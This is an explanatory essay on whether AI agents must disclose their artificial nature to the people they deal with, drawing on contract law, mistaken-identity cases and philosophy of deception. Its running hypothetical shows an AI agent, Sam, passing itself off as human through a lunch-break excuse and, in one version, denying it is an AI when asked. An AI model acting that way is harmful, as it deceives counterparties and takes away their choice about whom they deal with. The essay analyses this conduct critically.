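# Whether AI agents must disclose their nature when dealing with humans

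## What it means for an AI agent to disclose its nature

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that converses or acts for someone with little step-by-step human direction. Businesses use agents to sell, negotiate, collect debts and answer customers, and private people use them to write messages and run errands. The person or business an agent acts for is its deployer, and the human it deals with is the counterparty. The counterparty may not know that they are dealing with an AI. Lawyers, regulators and philosophers disagree about whether the counterparty must be told, and about what should happen to a deal if they aren't.

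One invented sale brings out most of the difficulties. A woman advertises her used car for $8,000. Someone texts her, asks about the service history and the tyres, haggles politely and settles on $7,400. The money arrives, a driver collects the car, and a week later she learns that she had bargained with an AI agent. Call the agent Sam, and suppose that the conversation went in one of three ways:

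- In version one, Sam writes nothing about what it is. The messages are unsigned, all of them concern the car, and she never asks.
- In version two, Sam introduces itself by that name and blames a slow reply on its lunch break.
- In version three, she asks whether she is texting with a real person, and Sam answers that it is human.

The car, the price and the payment are the same in every version. If she has a complaint in version three but not in version one, it is about the conversation rather than the deal.

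### Who deploys Sam

Sam's deployer might be a dealership that buys used cars for resale, or a private man who told the assistant on his phone to find him a hatchback for under $7,500. The seller could receive identical texts from either, but her legal position would differ. Consumer-protection law mostly binds businesses, and a regulator has reason to pursue a dealership that runs Sam in thousands of conversations a month. Against another private person, she can usually rely only on the general law of contract and deceit, and would have to bring a small claim herself.

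The dealership chose Sam's wording, or at least could have, and it can add one notice that reaches every customer. The private man may not know how his assistant introduces itself. Someone who texts a large company has probably met a chatbot before, and has more reason to suspect one than a woman selling her car to an apparent neighbour.

### Three duties that go by the name of disclosure

Upfront disclosure means telling the counterparty at the start, without being asked, that they are dealing with an AI. Disclosure on request means telling them only if they ask. A ban on claiming to be human requires less than either, since the agent may stay silent or even dodge the question as long as it does not pass itself off as a person. The table applies each duty to the car sale and adds a case where the seller asks Sam whether it is an AI and Sam replies that it would rather stick to discussing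 the car.

| | Upfront disclosure | Disclosure on request | Ban on claiming to be human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version one: silence | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Version two: human name and lunch break | Breach | No breach | Depends on whether the ban covers implied claims |
| Version three: denial when asked | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Sam dodges the question | Breach | Breach | No breach |

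Version two is the difficult case. The message is false, because software doesn't take lunch breaks, and it naturally suggests a sender with a body and a working day. But Sam never wrote "I am human", so a ban that covers only express claims would miss it. A duty to disclose on request would miss it too, because a seller who believes the message has no reason to ask. That duty has the same weakness in general, since it protects only people who already suspect something.

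Telling the seller that Sam is an AI is also different from telling her whose AI it is, and Sam could do either without the other. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, lists the two separately in the guide to its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can adopt as their own. Among the kinds of information that a law might require, the guide includes the identity of the party deploying a system and a notice to people that they are interacting with the system.

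The drafters considered putting a disclosure duty into the Model Law but decided against it because they did not want separate contract rules for deals between humans and deals with software. Article 9 therefore leaves any duty to disclose, and the consequences of breaking it, to a country's other laws. Article 10 adds that, unless the law provides otherwise, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a rule just because it used an automated system. If another law required the dealership to identify Sam as an AI, the dealership could not excuse itself by saying that the software left the notice out.

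### The seller's mistake and the machine's mistake

Lawyers use the term "mistake" for two different errors, and it is easy to confuse legal authority on one with legal authority on the other. One is the seller's false belief that a human is texting her. The other would be the agent's own error about price or terms, as when Sam misplaces a digit and offers $74,000 for the car.

After the slip, the deployer wants to get out of the deal and the seller wants to hold him to the figure. Telling the seller at the start that Sam was software would not have prevented the slip. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) discusses similar cases from Singapore. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, a shop's website automatically confirmed orders for commercial laser printers at far too low a price, and the court undid the contracts for unilateral mistake, meaning a false belief held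 by only one party. In *Quoine v B2C2*, trading software bought cryptocurrency at erroneous exchange rates, and the Court of Appeal let the buyer keep it, with one judge dissenting on the question of mistake. Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law, which countries may choose to adopt, prevents the other side from relying on an automated action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it. A seller who accepted $74,000 for a car advertised at $8,000 would probably lose under that test.

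None of this helps a seller who would have refused to deal with a machine. Both sides understood the terms, but she was mistaken about what she was talking to, and disclosure is the obvious remedy for that mistake.

### Why the deployer is the contracting party

She did not contract with Sam, because Sam has no legal personality. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and owe obligations, which includes being able to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. Humans and companies have it. The Law Commission (2025), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, says in a discussion paper on AI that AI systems currently have none, so somebody else has to answer for them.

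Lawyers agree that this somebody is normally the deployer, but disagree on the legal basis. Holder and McDonald (2026), in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, rely on the law of agency, under which an employee or broker can bind the person they act for. Seng and Tan object that an agent in the legal sense must be a person. They cite the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law, under which a computer is not an agent "because it is not a person". On their view, software is an instrument, and what it does is the deployer's own act. In an example they borrow, an owner who trains his dog to fetch beer from the local shop on credit owes for the beer even when he didn't send the dog.

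The choice of theory could matter in version three. A deployer who thinks of Sam as his agent may argue that he never authorised it to lie. That argument is weak if Sam is his instrument, because the statement was then his own.

The instrument theory fits the current texts better. The official comments on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for American states, describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. UNCITRAL took the same approach in Article 7, which attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system to perform it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The deployer need not know about each message, and an unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution.

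Seng and Tan relied partly on the claim that the software of 2021 lacked real autonomy. That claim is harder to defend for agents that now work unsupervised for hours, and Holder and McDonald cite critics who think this autonomy makes it harder to attribute an agent's actions to a human. But the legal argument does not depend on the claim, because software, however sophisticated, is not a legal person until the law makes it one. American courts can probably avoid ruling on machine consciousness or personhood. Patel (2026) argues in *Contracting By Agent* that a judge can decide whether a transaction binds the human principal without settling either question.

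In all three versions, the seller's contract is with a human or a company that paid for the car and owns it, although she wasn't talking to a human. Her position is weaker than it first looks, because she was right to think that she had a real buyer.

It is easier to attribute Sam's words to the deployer than to attribute knowledge to the deployer. The Law Commission gives the example of a company whose AI system handles all its messages to investors and learns that false statements bring in more money. No employee reads the messages. Under English financial law it is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly, but the company may not have known about any particular statement, and recklessness may be hard to prove if the risk looked remote. Investors could therefore be misled without any criminal liability. The private man in version three is in a similar position if it never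 occurred to him that his assistant would deny being an AI. UNCITRAL's working group discussed a rule for determining a deployer's state of mind from how the system was designed and put into operation, but left the matter to judges.

Legislators could change who the contracting party is. The Law Commission lists arguments for giving some AI systems legal personality, including that it would fill gaps in liability and might encourage innovation. However, developers could use such systems as liability shields, and it is unclear how an AI would hold the funds to pay a claim. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a Delaware proposal for an "artificial intelligence company" that could sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits in its own name while an AI agent ran its daily affairs. The company would have a single human or corporate member and operate within a supervised trial. Stan pointed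 out that the plan was written by the official who would run the scheme and the founder of the firm building it. The plan was still a proposal in November, when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported a big open question about transparency. By contrast, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported that a Kentucky legislator had proposed a bill to confirm that AI cannot count as a person. If Sam bought the car for a Delaware company of this kind, no human would be running the buyer from day to day, and the seller's mistake would be closer to a mistake about the other party itself.

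### What can follow from non-disclosure

The most drastic outcome is that the contract is void, meaning it never existed. Either party can rely on that, and so can an outsider whose rights depend on it. In common-law countries, ownership of the car would generally not have passed, so if the dealership had already resold it, the seller could in principle claim it back from a new owner who did nothing wrong. Courts are therefore wary of finding a contract void. Holder and McDonald note that in English law a unilateral mistake typically does not make a contract void unless the other party knew of it. A deployer who sends Sam out under a human name may well know of the mistake, but for most kinds of mistake that knowledge alone does not make the contract void.

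A voidable contract stands unless the wronged party cancels it, which only she can do. This cancellation, called rescission, returns both sides to where they started: she repays the $7,400 and gets the car back. She can also let the sale stand if she likes the price. She can lose the right to rescind if she carries on with the deal after learning the truth, if she waits too long, or if an innocent third person buys the car in the meantime. The usual ground for rescission is misrepresentation, which the New Law Journal defines for English law as a false statement by one party, or that party's agent, that induces the other to enter into the contract. Version three contains a false statement, but she would have to show that it induced her to sell.

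Damages are money claimed by a person who has suffered a loss. If the car was worth $7,400, the seller has probably lost nothing that a court can measure, however much she resents the lie. Rescission would at least give her the car back. The legal basis for damages is also less clear than the result. Holder and McDonald base a deployer's liability for an agent's breach of contract on vicarious liability, the doctrine that makes employers pay for the wrongs of their staff. Seng and Tan, writing about negligence, reply to arguments of this kind that the doctrine requires the wrongdoer to be a person. They would instead ask whether the deployer took reasonable care in choosing, testing and monitoring the software.

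In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a Legal Statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues that includes guidance on damages. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement concludes that existing English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. Another firm, Stevens & Bolton, cautions that the statement does not bind courts and covers only harm that nobody intended. It would not cover a dealership that instructed Sam to deny being an AI.

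A regulatory penalty works differently because a public authority usually imposes it, and the seller cannot. Bot disclosure statutes in some American states work partly this way. The dealership might pay a fine to the state while its contract with the seller remained valid, in which case she would gain nothing tangible from reporting it.

The sale may also stand, with nobody owing anybody anything. Contracts are binding unless someone shows why they should not be, so in version one, where the sale is between two private people at a fair price, the seller has to show why it should not stand.

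## Moral arguments about hiding an artificial nature

Even if the law lets the car sale stand, the seller may have a fair complaint about how Sam's deployer treated her. Whether anyone lied to or deceived her depends partly on how those terms are defined. Several writers argue that AI should identify itself whether or not silence counts as deception.

### Lying, deceiving and keeping quiet

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the four conditions of the traditional definition of lying: a person makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person and intends that person to believe it. The statement is a lie even if nobody believes it.

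In version three, where Sam answers that it is human, there is clearly a statement and an addressee. It is less clear that there is a belief or an intention, because Sam may have neither. But a person can lie through a machine, for example by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine, and a dealership that instructs Sam to deny being an AI lies to the seller in the same way. The dealership also can't excuse the denial as ordinary haggling, because the seller asked sincerely and had no reason to discount the answer. Some philosophers doubt that "That is the highest I can go" is a lie between negotiators, but only because both sides know that such claims may be bluffs.

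The private man who never thought about the matter is not a liar on this definition, although his seller read the same false sentence. Danaher's definition of robotic deception in *Robot Betrayal* does cover him. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the norms people associate with that signal, and doing so serves a further end of the robot's or a third party's. The denial served the man's end of buying a cheap hatchback, so it deceived his seller whatever he intended.

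In version two, Sam's excuse about its lunch break is probably a lie about lunch, but Sam could deceive the seller about being human without it. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This doesn't require a statement. An unmarried person, for example, can deceive people by wearing a wedding ring. If Sam had a surname, made typing errors and paused before each reply, it could mislead the seller without saying anything false. A first name alone is weaker evidence that Sam is human, since people know that assistants such as Siri have names.

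Philosophers disagree about whether it is deceptive to stay silent about an AI agent's nature. Under the traditional definition of lying, no one can lie by omission, but many philosophers accept that silence can deceive. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count it as deception to let someone continue in a false belief. Their view would cover a dealership that keeps quiet about its AI agent because it knows sellers assume they are dealing with a human. The definition quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* similarly includes deliberately withholding information when this misleads someone into a false conclusion. Narrower definitions require the deceiver to cause or sustain the false belief, so they may not cover a seller who already assumed the agent was human.

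Someone texting with an AI agent may falsely believe that it is human, or may never think about who is texting. Some philosophers would not call the second case deception, because the person lacks a true belief but has not formed a false one.

### Red flags and counterfeit people

In *Turing's Red Flag*, AI researcher Walsh (2015) proposed a law requiring designers to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and requiring the systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The name recalls a British act of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of each motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh reasoned that the public deserves a warning because people overestimate what machines can do and a new technology is most dangerous before society has adjusted to it.

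He admitted that the 1865 act was too restrictive and accepted that society might repeal his own law once AI became normal. This part of his argument is weaker now than in 2015 because AI agents are no longer rare. Still, a technology can become common before people adjust to it, and the seller didn't suspect Sam.

Bots never tire, calculate odds accurately and can track past play, so Walsh expected most people playing online poker to want to know, for the sake of fairness, whether an opponent was a bot. This argument does not depend on bots being new. He also applied the duty to disclose to dealings between machines. For example, someone who sends a bot to negotiate for a car would want the dealer's side to disclose whether it was a bot or a person.

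The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted a much harsher law. In a 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, he called for a ban on making "counterfeit people" and on passing them along. He also proposed watermarks like the pattern that protects banknotes, with severe penalties for removing them. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

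1. People tend to trust anything that seems human.
2. Once convincing imitations are common, people have to keep checking whom they are dealing with, and trust declines.
3. The companies and other powerful actors that control the imitations can use people's trust to manipulate them.
4. People who can't keep up may stop trying and become passive, while democracy needs active and informed citizens.
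5. Society should outlaw anything that threatens democracy or freedom in this way, and punish those responsible.

Danaher is not persuaded by Dennett's argument. He points out that the same technology can also give people more control over their lives, for instance through personal tutoring, and that Dennett has to assume the harmful uses will far outweigh the helpful ones. But he rejects the charge that Dennett contradicted himself. Dennett had long held that a system has beliefs if it is useful to treat it as having them, and critics inferred that he had no grounds for calling an AI a counterfeit person. Danaher replies that having beliefs is not enough to make something a person, and that large numbers of imitations controlled by the powerful would be dangerous anyway.

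Dennett's argument about the threat to democracy is hard to apply to the sale of a $7,400 car. His point about declining trust does apply, because each time people discover that someone like Sam is an AI, they have more reason to doubt the next stranger who texts. That harm falls on everyone who deals with strangers, and the seller bears only a small share of it.

Two of Pasquale's rules for people who build AI, in *The New Laws of Robotics*, are that AI systems should not counterfeit humanity and that they must always indicate who created, controls and owns them. In an interview with Lawrence Joseph for the magazine *Commonweal*, he argued that human relationships will lose value if machines may freely imitate people, just as real money loses value when there is enough fake money. This argument rests on the premise that people are equals who owe one another care partly because they share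 bodies, needs and fears, none of which a programmed imitation has. The Jakarta Post's *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (2019) reported that he applied the rule against counterfeiting humanity to Duplex, a Google assistant that phoned hotels to confirm reservations without mentioning that it was a computer.

The comparison with counterfeit money is limited because a shopkeeper who takes a forged note is left with worthless paper. The seller got real dollars from a real buyer, so she can call only the conversation fake.

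### Respect for the seller's choice

The moral arguments about hiding an artificial nature are mostly about society, but Marchegiani (2024), in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, starts from the individual. He argues that failing to disclose a conversational AI diminishes the user's autonomy, meaning her capacity to make her own decisions. Applied to the car sale, in which an AI agent texts the seller, the argument needs three premises: the seller has a right to decide what she deals with for her own reasons, even if other people find them silly; she can't exercise that right while she is wrong about what is texting her; and the deployer could correct her with almost no effort.

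The argument also works without showing that anyone intended to deceive. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that Marchegiani considers the central problem to be users' false beliefs and the effect on their autonomy. She doubts that giving an AI human-like features is always deception, if deception requires an intention to mislead.

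Telling people that they are dealing with an AI is of little use if they have no alternative. A seller can wait for another buyer, but a debtor whose creditor uses only AI agents can't go elsewhere. The primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) therefore pairs a right to be told about the AI with a right to refuse the interaction where it could harm human dignity.

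In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) make a related argument about dignity. They observe that chatbots imitate human conversation without the moral and rational capacities that mutual respect requires, while people often treat them as they would another moral agent. Someone who is polite to a chatbot is therefore showing respect to something that cannot return it. Disclosure would only partly answer this complaint, because people may go on treating a chatbot as a person after they know what it is.

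### What Sam pretends and what it hides

Danaher's main contribution is to divide robotic deception by what the false signal is about. The signal can misrepresent the outside world, as when a medical robot misreports a patient's health to sell treatment. It can suggest a capacity or inner state the robot lacks. Or it can conceal a capacity the robot has, as when a robot turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording.

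Danaher thinks that a robot usually doesn't deceive anyone by signalling an inner state it appears to lack. Nobody can look inside another mind, so consistent behaviour is the best evidence of feelings and intentions, in robots as in people. If Sam writes that it is pleased with the price, he would not call the message deceptive merely because software sent it. This reasoning doesn't justify the claim about the lunch break, because a lunch break is not an inner state.

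The more serious wrong in the car sale is probably what Sam conceals. The seller thinks she is haggling with someone who has an ordinary memory and limited time. Sam can haggle all night, may be conducting thousands of similar negotiations, and can store every word. The seller might have bargained differently had she known this.

Danaher treats this kind of concealment as betrayal only within what he calls a thick relation, such as friendship, which rests on shared history and loyalty. His standard example of a thin relation is a market exchange, where moral duties are minimal. On this view, the deployer may have deceived the seller but did not betray her. The deployer of an AI companion would owe its user more, and the deployer of an agent in a role like a lawyer's might too.

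### Objections to a duty to disclose

One moral objection to a duty to disclose, separate from the free-speech objections to state compulsion, is that people who bargain may keep most facts about themselves private. A human buyer need not mention that he is rich or desperate for a car. But sellers know that some buyers are rich and don't expect to be told, whereas a seller who unknowingly deals with an AI agent assumes that the buyer is human. The deployer also reveals nothing very personal by admitting that he used software. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues more broadly that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception than people ordinarily apply to one another.

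Not every use of AI seems worth mentioning, however. Sahebi and Montefiore (2026), in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, contrast using AI to tidy meeting notes with having it write a eulogy for an old friend. In the version that Rationale republished, they conclude that people should disclose AI use in non-trivial cases, and that withholding this information is wrong if others deserve to have it. Under this test, somebody still has to decide when a seller, for example, deserves to know.

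A deployer might also reply that $7,400 is a fair price whoever typed the messages. But poker players want to know about a bot even when the cards are dealt fairly, because its stamina and calculation affect who wins. Haggling is similar to the extent that Sam's abilities moved the price. If the seller had advertised a fixed price and Sam had paid it, the deployer's reply would be much stronger. Her only complaint would then be that she would have refused to deal with a machine, and a seller who didn't care about that would have lost almost nothing.

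Disclosure may also do harm if people are prejudiced against AI and reject good advice once they learn its source. Danaher reports that Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell defend robotic deception when it serves a greater good, and ignoring a correct warning can harm a patient. But distrust of an AI adviser isn't always prejudice, and a deployer who believes in the advice can offer evidence of its quality along with the disclosure. A deployer who profits from hiding the AI is also a poor judge of the greater good. The defence might justify concealment in a medical emergency, but it would hardly justify concealment to save $600 on a car.

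Finally, people can read a notice and still behave as before. Monti et al. (2026) cite decades of research in which people applied social rules to machines they knew were machines. The University of Sydney's *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* supports mandatory disclosure but warns that it "will not be enough". How far this counts against a notice depends on its purpose. If the aim is to respect the seller's choice, it is enough that she notices and understands the notice, even if she then ignores it. But a notice meant to prevent manipulation, as Dennett wanted, fails if people remain just as easy to manipulate.

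### Volunteering the truth and not denying it

The case for a duty not to deny being an AI is much stronger than the case for a duty to volunteer it. A denial that the deployer wanted is a lie on the traditional definition, and it plainly breaks Pasquale's rule. The argument from choice is also strongest here, because a seller who asks has shown that the answer matters to her. Most objections about privacy and irrelevance are much weaker here, since a buyer's right to keep quiet about his money doesn't entitle him to lie about it when asked.

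*Mirages* (2023) treats a truthful answer to the question "are you a human or a machine?" as the most basic level of transparency. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that current models should disclose that they are AI when asked, though they could still play a role such as customer-support agent.

Dodging the question of whether one is an AI falls between silence and denial. When Walsh asked Siri whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" this, and he thought the answer came close to breaking his proposed law. A dodge is not a lie, and it may even alert the seller, because a human would normally say they were human. But it withholds the truth from someone who has asked for it, so the argument from choice counts against it.

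The case for disclosing without being asked rests on Walsh's warning and his point about fairness, on Dennett's and Pasquale's fears for trust, and on respect for people's choices when they would care but are unlikely to ask. The strength of these reasons depends on the setting. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI "twins" that imitate particular people, similarly concludes that deployers should generally disclose, with narrow exceptions when little is at stake. In version one, the dealership operates at a scale that gives it a fairly strong moral duty to volunteer the truth. The private man's duty is weaker, though he too should make sure that his assistant does not claim to be human.

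## Mistake about the other party in common-law countries

A breach of a moral duty does not by itself undo a sale. To get her car back, the seller needs a legal ground, and the obvious one is mistake, since she believed that a human was texting her. English judges have decided cases on mistaken identity since the 1850s. In most of them, a fraudster has disappeared with the money and two honest people both claim the goods.

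Judges distinguish the other party's identity from attributes such as wealth. A mistake about identity can make a contract void, while a mistake about an attribute cannot, although the contract may be voidable if the other party caused the mistake by lying. The distinction matters most to an innocent person who later bought the goods, because they may have to give them up if the first contract was void.

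### Orders sent by post

In *Boulton v Jones* (1857), Jones sent a written order for leather hose to a dealer named Brocklehurst. Brocklehurst had sold his business that day to his foreman, Boulton, who filled the order without mentioning the change. Jones used the hose and then refused to pay Boulton. The court held that the two men had no contract, because Jones had addressed his offer to Brocklehurst and nobody else could accept it. The seller's identity also mattered to Jones because Brocklehurst owed him money, and he had meant to set the price off against that debt.

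In *Mistake As To The Person With Whom The Contract Is Made*, part of an old American handbook, Clark gave two reasons for this rule: people consider the credit and character of those they deal with, and the other party never had the substitute in mind.

*Cundy v Lindsay* (1878) applied the same idea to fraud. A man named Blenkarn rented a room in Wood Street, London, and wrote to Lindsay & Co., a linen manufacturer. He signed his letters so that his name looked like Blenkiron & Co., a respectable firm in the same street. Lindsay sent him 250 dozen handkerchiefs. Blenkarn never paid for them and sold them to Cundy, who suspected nothing. The House of Lords held that Lindsay had no contract with Blenkarn, because it had meant to deal with Blenkiron and had never thought of Blenkarn. The handkerchiefs therefore still belonged to Lindsay, and Cundy had to pay Lindsay their value even though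 he had paid Blenkarn.

*King's Norton Metal v Edridge* (1897) reached the opposite result. A fraudster ordered brass rivet wire on letterhead that described a large factory and several depots. The firm on the letterhead did not exist, so the manufacturer could not have had another customer in mind. It had meant to sell to whoever wrote the letters, and was wrong only about that person's wealth. The contract was voidable, and the manufacturer could not recover the wire from the innocent firm that had bought it from the fraudster.

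### Buyers who appear in person

The courts have been much less willing to find a contract void when the parties met in person. In *Phillips v Brooks* (1919), a man chose a ring in a jeweller's shop, wrote a cheque and introduced himself as Sir George Bullough. The jeweller found Sir George's address in a directory and let the man take the ring. By the time the cheque bounced, the man had pawned the ring. The judge decided that the jeweller had intended to sell to the customer in front of him, even though he would not have handed over the ring without the lie. The contract was therefore only voidable, and the pawnbroker had good title to the ring.

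*Lewis v Averay* (1971) involved a private car sale much like the one with Sam. The buyer of a Mini Cooper claimed to be Richard Greene, the actor who played Robin Hood on television, and showed the owner a pass to Pinewood film studios. His cheque bounced after he had resold the car to Mr Averay for £200. The Court of Appeal presumed that the owner had meant to deal with the man in front of him and let Averay keep the car. According to e-lawresources' *Lewis v Avery*, a summary for students, all the judges criticised *Ingram v Little*, in which owners who had sold their car face to face to an impostor won against an innocent dealer. Lord Denning, one of the judges, went further and rejected the distinction between identity and attributes, pointing out that a man's name is itself an attribute.

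### Shogun Finance v Hudson

The House of Lords, then the highest English court, had a chance to abandon the distinction in *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* (2003). A man went to a car showroom with a driving licence belonging to a Mr Patel. He wanted a car on hire purchase, an arrangement in which a finance company owns the car until the customer has paid for it. The dealer passed on the details by telephone to the finance company, Shogun, which checked Mr Patel's credit record and told the dealer to release the car. The man sold it to Mr Hudson and disappeared. A 1964 statute protected Hudson only if the man who sold him the car was the customer under the hire-purchase agreement.

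The judges decided by three votes to two that he was not, so Hudson lost the car. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports two lines of reasoning in the majority. Lord Hobhouse relied on the written agreement, which named Mr Patel as the customer, and refused to let other evidence contradict it. Lord Phillips concluded that Shogun and the fraudster had not reached any agreement with each other.

Lord Nicholls, one of the two dissenters, thought that fraud gives the victim a right to withdraw but does not show that the victim never agreed. He imagined a buyer who pays for a football shirt because the seller claims that Bobby Moore wore it in the 1966 World Cup final. The buyer wanted only Moore's shirt but has still agreed to buy the shirt on offer. In the same way, a person who hands goods to a crook has agreed to deal with that crook. Lord Nicholls also saw little difference between a crook who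 pretends to be rich and one who pretends to be a particular rich man, since both lies are meant to persuade the seller that the buyer can pay. He and Lord Millett would have treated all these contracts as voidable, whether made in writing or in person. Litigation Letter's *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* reported their reasoning that Shogun had authorised the dealer to hand the car to the man in the showroom.

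The dissenters had the better argument about fairness. Shogun chose to release a car based on a licence and a credit check, while Hudson had no way to discover the fraud. But the majority's view is the law. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, a contract is void if someone accepts an offer they know was not meant for them, or if the written contract identifies somebody else as the party. It is only voidable if the false identity does not belong to a real person, or if the parties deal face to face. LawTeacher's *Lewis v Averay*, updated in March 2026, confirms that English courts still apply the face-to-face presumption.

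### Whether being human is part of Sam's identity

A sale by text message fits neither pattern neatly. The parties never met, and although the texts are in writing, no document sets out the buyer's name and address as Shogun's form did. It makes little difference to the seller whether a judge compares her to the wire manufacturer or to the owner of the Mini Cooper, because she meant to sell to whoever was texting her and would pay.

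Her contract might be void if Sam had pretended to be a particular person, such as the neighbour who had already asked about the car. Calling itself Sam is not enough, because the name does not refer to anyone else she had in mind. The description "human" does not identify a particular person either.

The deployer can also argue that he is the contracting party, so the seller was mistaken only about the go-between. If a buyer's brother had sent the texts and she had taken him for the buyer's wife, nobody would think the sale void. On this view, a mistake about whether the go-between is human is no different.

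This seems right for an ordinary sale, although the seller may not have known there was a go-between and may have thought the writer was the buyer. English law often tolerates that too, under its rules on undisclosed principals. American law reached a similar position by asking whether identity mattered to the deal. Page, in *Sec 259 Materiality Of Mistake As To Adversary Party*, gives the example of someone who was willing to contract with anyone entitled to lease a certain canal boat, and so could not escape the contract just because he was wrong about who owned it. A woman who advertises her car to the public is in much the same position. She could object that she would never have sold to a machine, but the buyer was the person the machine was acting for.

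### A mistake the other side knows about

Another English doctrine of mistake, unilateral mistake, might help her. One party's mistake can undo a contract if the other party knew of it. The leading case is *Smith v Hughes* (1871). A farmer showed a sample of oats to a racehorse trainer's manager, and the trainer agreed to buy. The oats were new, and the trainer, who wanted old ones, refused to complete the purchase. The judge told the jury to find for the trainer if the farmer had believed that the trainer thought he was buying old oats.

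The appeal judges ordered a new trial because this instruction was too generous to the trainer. The farmer had to know that the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats, not just that the trainer falsely believed the oats were old. The table sets out the possibilities, with the car sale alongside.

| What the other side knows | The oats | The car | Result, if nobody lied |
|---|---|---|---|
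| Nothing | The farmer doesn't know that the trainer thinks the oats are old | The deployer doesn't know that the seller thinks Sam is human | Contract binds |
| The false belief | The farmer knows that the trainer thinks the oats are old | The deployer knows that the seller thinks Sam is human | Contract binds |
| That the mistaken party takes the belief to be part of the bargain | The farmer knows that the trainer thinks he is promising old oats | The deployer knows that the seller thinks he is promising a human negotiator | No contract on the terms the deployer wants |

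Version one of the car sale, where Sam stays silent about what it is, normally falls in the second row at worst. *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an English case about a settlement over delay in unloading a ship, falls in the same row. An employee on one side calculated the sum as if unloading had finished on 13 October, when it had finished on the 24th. An employee on the other side noticed and said nothing. The settlement stood because the date was only the basis for the sum, not a term of the contract. Since deliberate silence about an error that changed the sum didn't undo that contract, an English court is very unlikely to undo one because a texting partner didn't say it was an AI.

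Singapore law is slightly more favourable to the seller. Under the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract is void if one party actually knew of the other's mistake about a fundamental term. A court may also treat a contract as voidable in equity, a body of rules that courts developed to soften the strict common law, if the other party merely had reason to realise the mistake but acted unconscionably in relation to it. The court left open whether the equitable rule covers mistakes that are not about terms. If it does, the seller might argue that the dealership exploited her error by giving Sam a human name and a lunch break. English authorities mostly doubt that any such equitable power exists.

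### When the customer pays for a human's work

The answer changes if the deployer is selling human work. Suppose a company charges $90 an hour for online tutoring with "Anna", and Anna is an AI agent. A parent who signs up would complain that she did not receive the human tutoring she paid for. She has made no mistake about identity, since her contract is with the company and the company exists.

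Whether she is right depends on what the company promised. Judges read a contract as a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood it. An advertisement with a first name, a biography and an hourly rate suggests a human teacher, and therapy sold as sessions with a named counsellor suggests a human even more strongly. A $10 monthly subscription for unlimited language practice at any hour does not suggest a human, so a customer who imagined one would probably have no claim.

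Older cases drew a similar line between personal work and work that anyone competent could do. In *Robson v Drummond* (1831), a customer had hired a carriage from a coachmaker who was to keep it painted and in repair. When the coachmaker retired, the customer did not have to accept the coachmaker's former partner, because he might have chosen the coachmaker for his taste and judgment. But in *British Waggon Co v Lea* (1880), a firm that hired out railway wagons could arrange for another company to repair them, since the customer had no reason to care which workmen did it. Tutoring and therapy are more like the coachmaker's work. A customer who books a removal van through a chatbot is buying the van and the movers, and has little reason to care that software took the booking.

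If the contract promises a human tutor, the parent hardly needs the law of mistake. The company breaks the contract by supplying an AI, so she can claim damages and, if the breach is serious, end the contract. Mistake becomes relevant if the company argues that it agreed only to provide software. If it knew she thought it was promising a human, the case belongs in the last row of the table, and the company can't hold her to a contract for AI tutoring.

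The car seller could try to get into the same position by stating in her advertisement that she bargains only with people. If the deployer read the advertisement, he could no longer dismiss her belief as a private assumption. But a court might still read the statement as a preference about how to talk rather than a term of the sale, so she would do better to require the buyer to confirm that a person is bargaining before she accepts a price. Giancaspro (2022), in *I, Contract*, similarly concludes that people usually cannot rely on mistake to escape a bad decision by their own software, and that they should settle in the contract who bears the risk.

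### Whose knowledge counts when software contracts

The cases about oats and ships assume that a human on the other side noticed something, but when Sam does the bargaining, perhaps no human did. The seller might text, "It's so nice to deal with a real person for once," and Sam might reply that the tyres look good and settle the price without the deployer ever reading the conversation.

*Quoine* is the most important decision on this problem. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency with software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. Boonen had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per unit of ether for when the exchange showed no adequate prices. In April 2017 Quoine, which ran the exchange, changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, and most of the orders that normally set the market price disappeared. The exchange then automatically closed out two customers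 who appeared unable to repay their loans. It bought ether for them from B2C2 in 13 trades, at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

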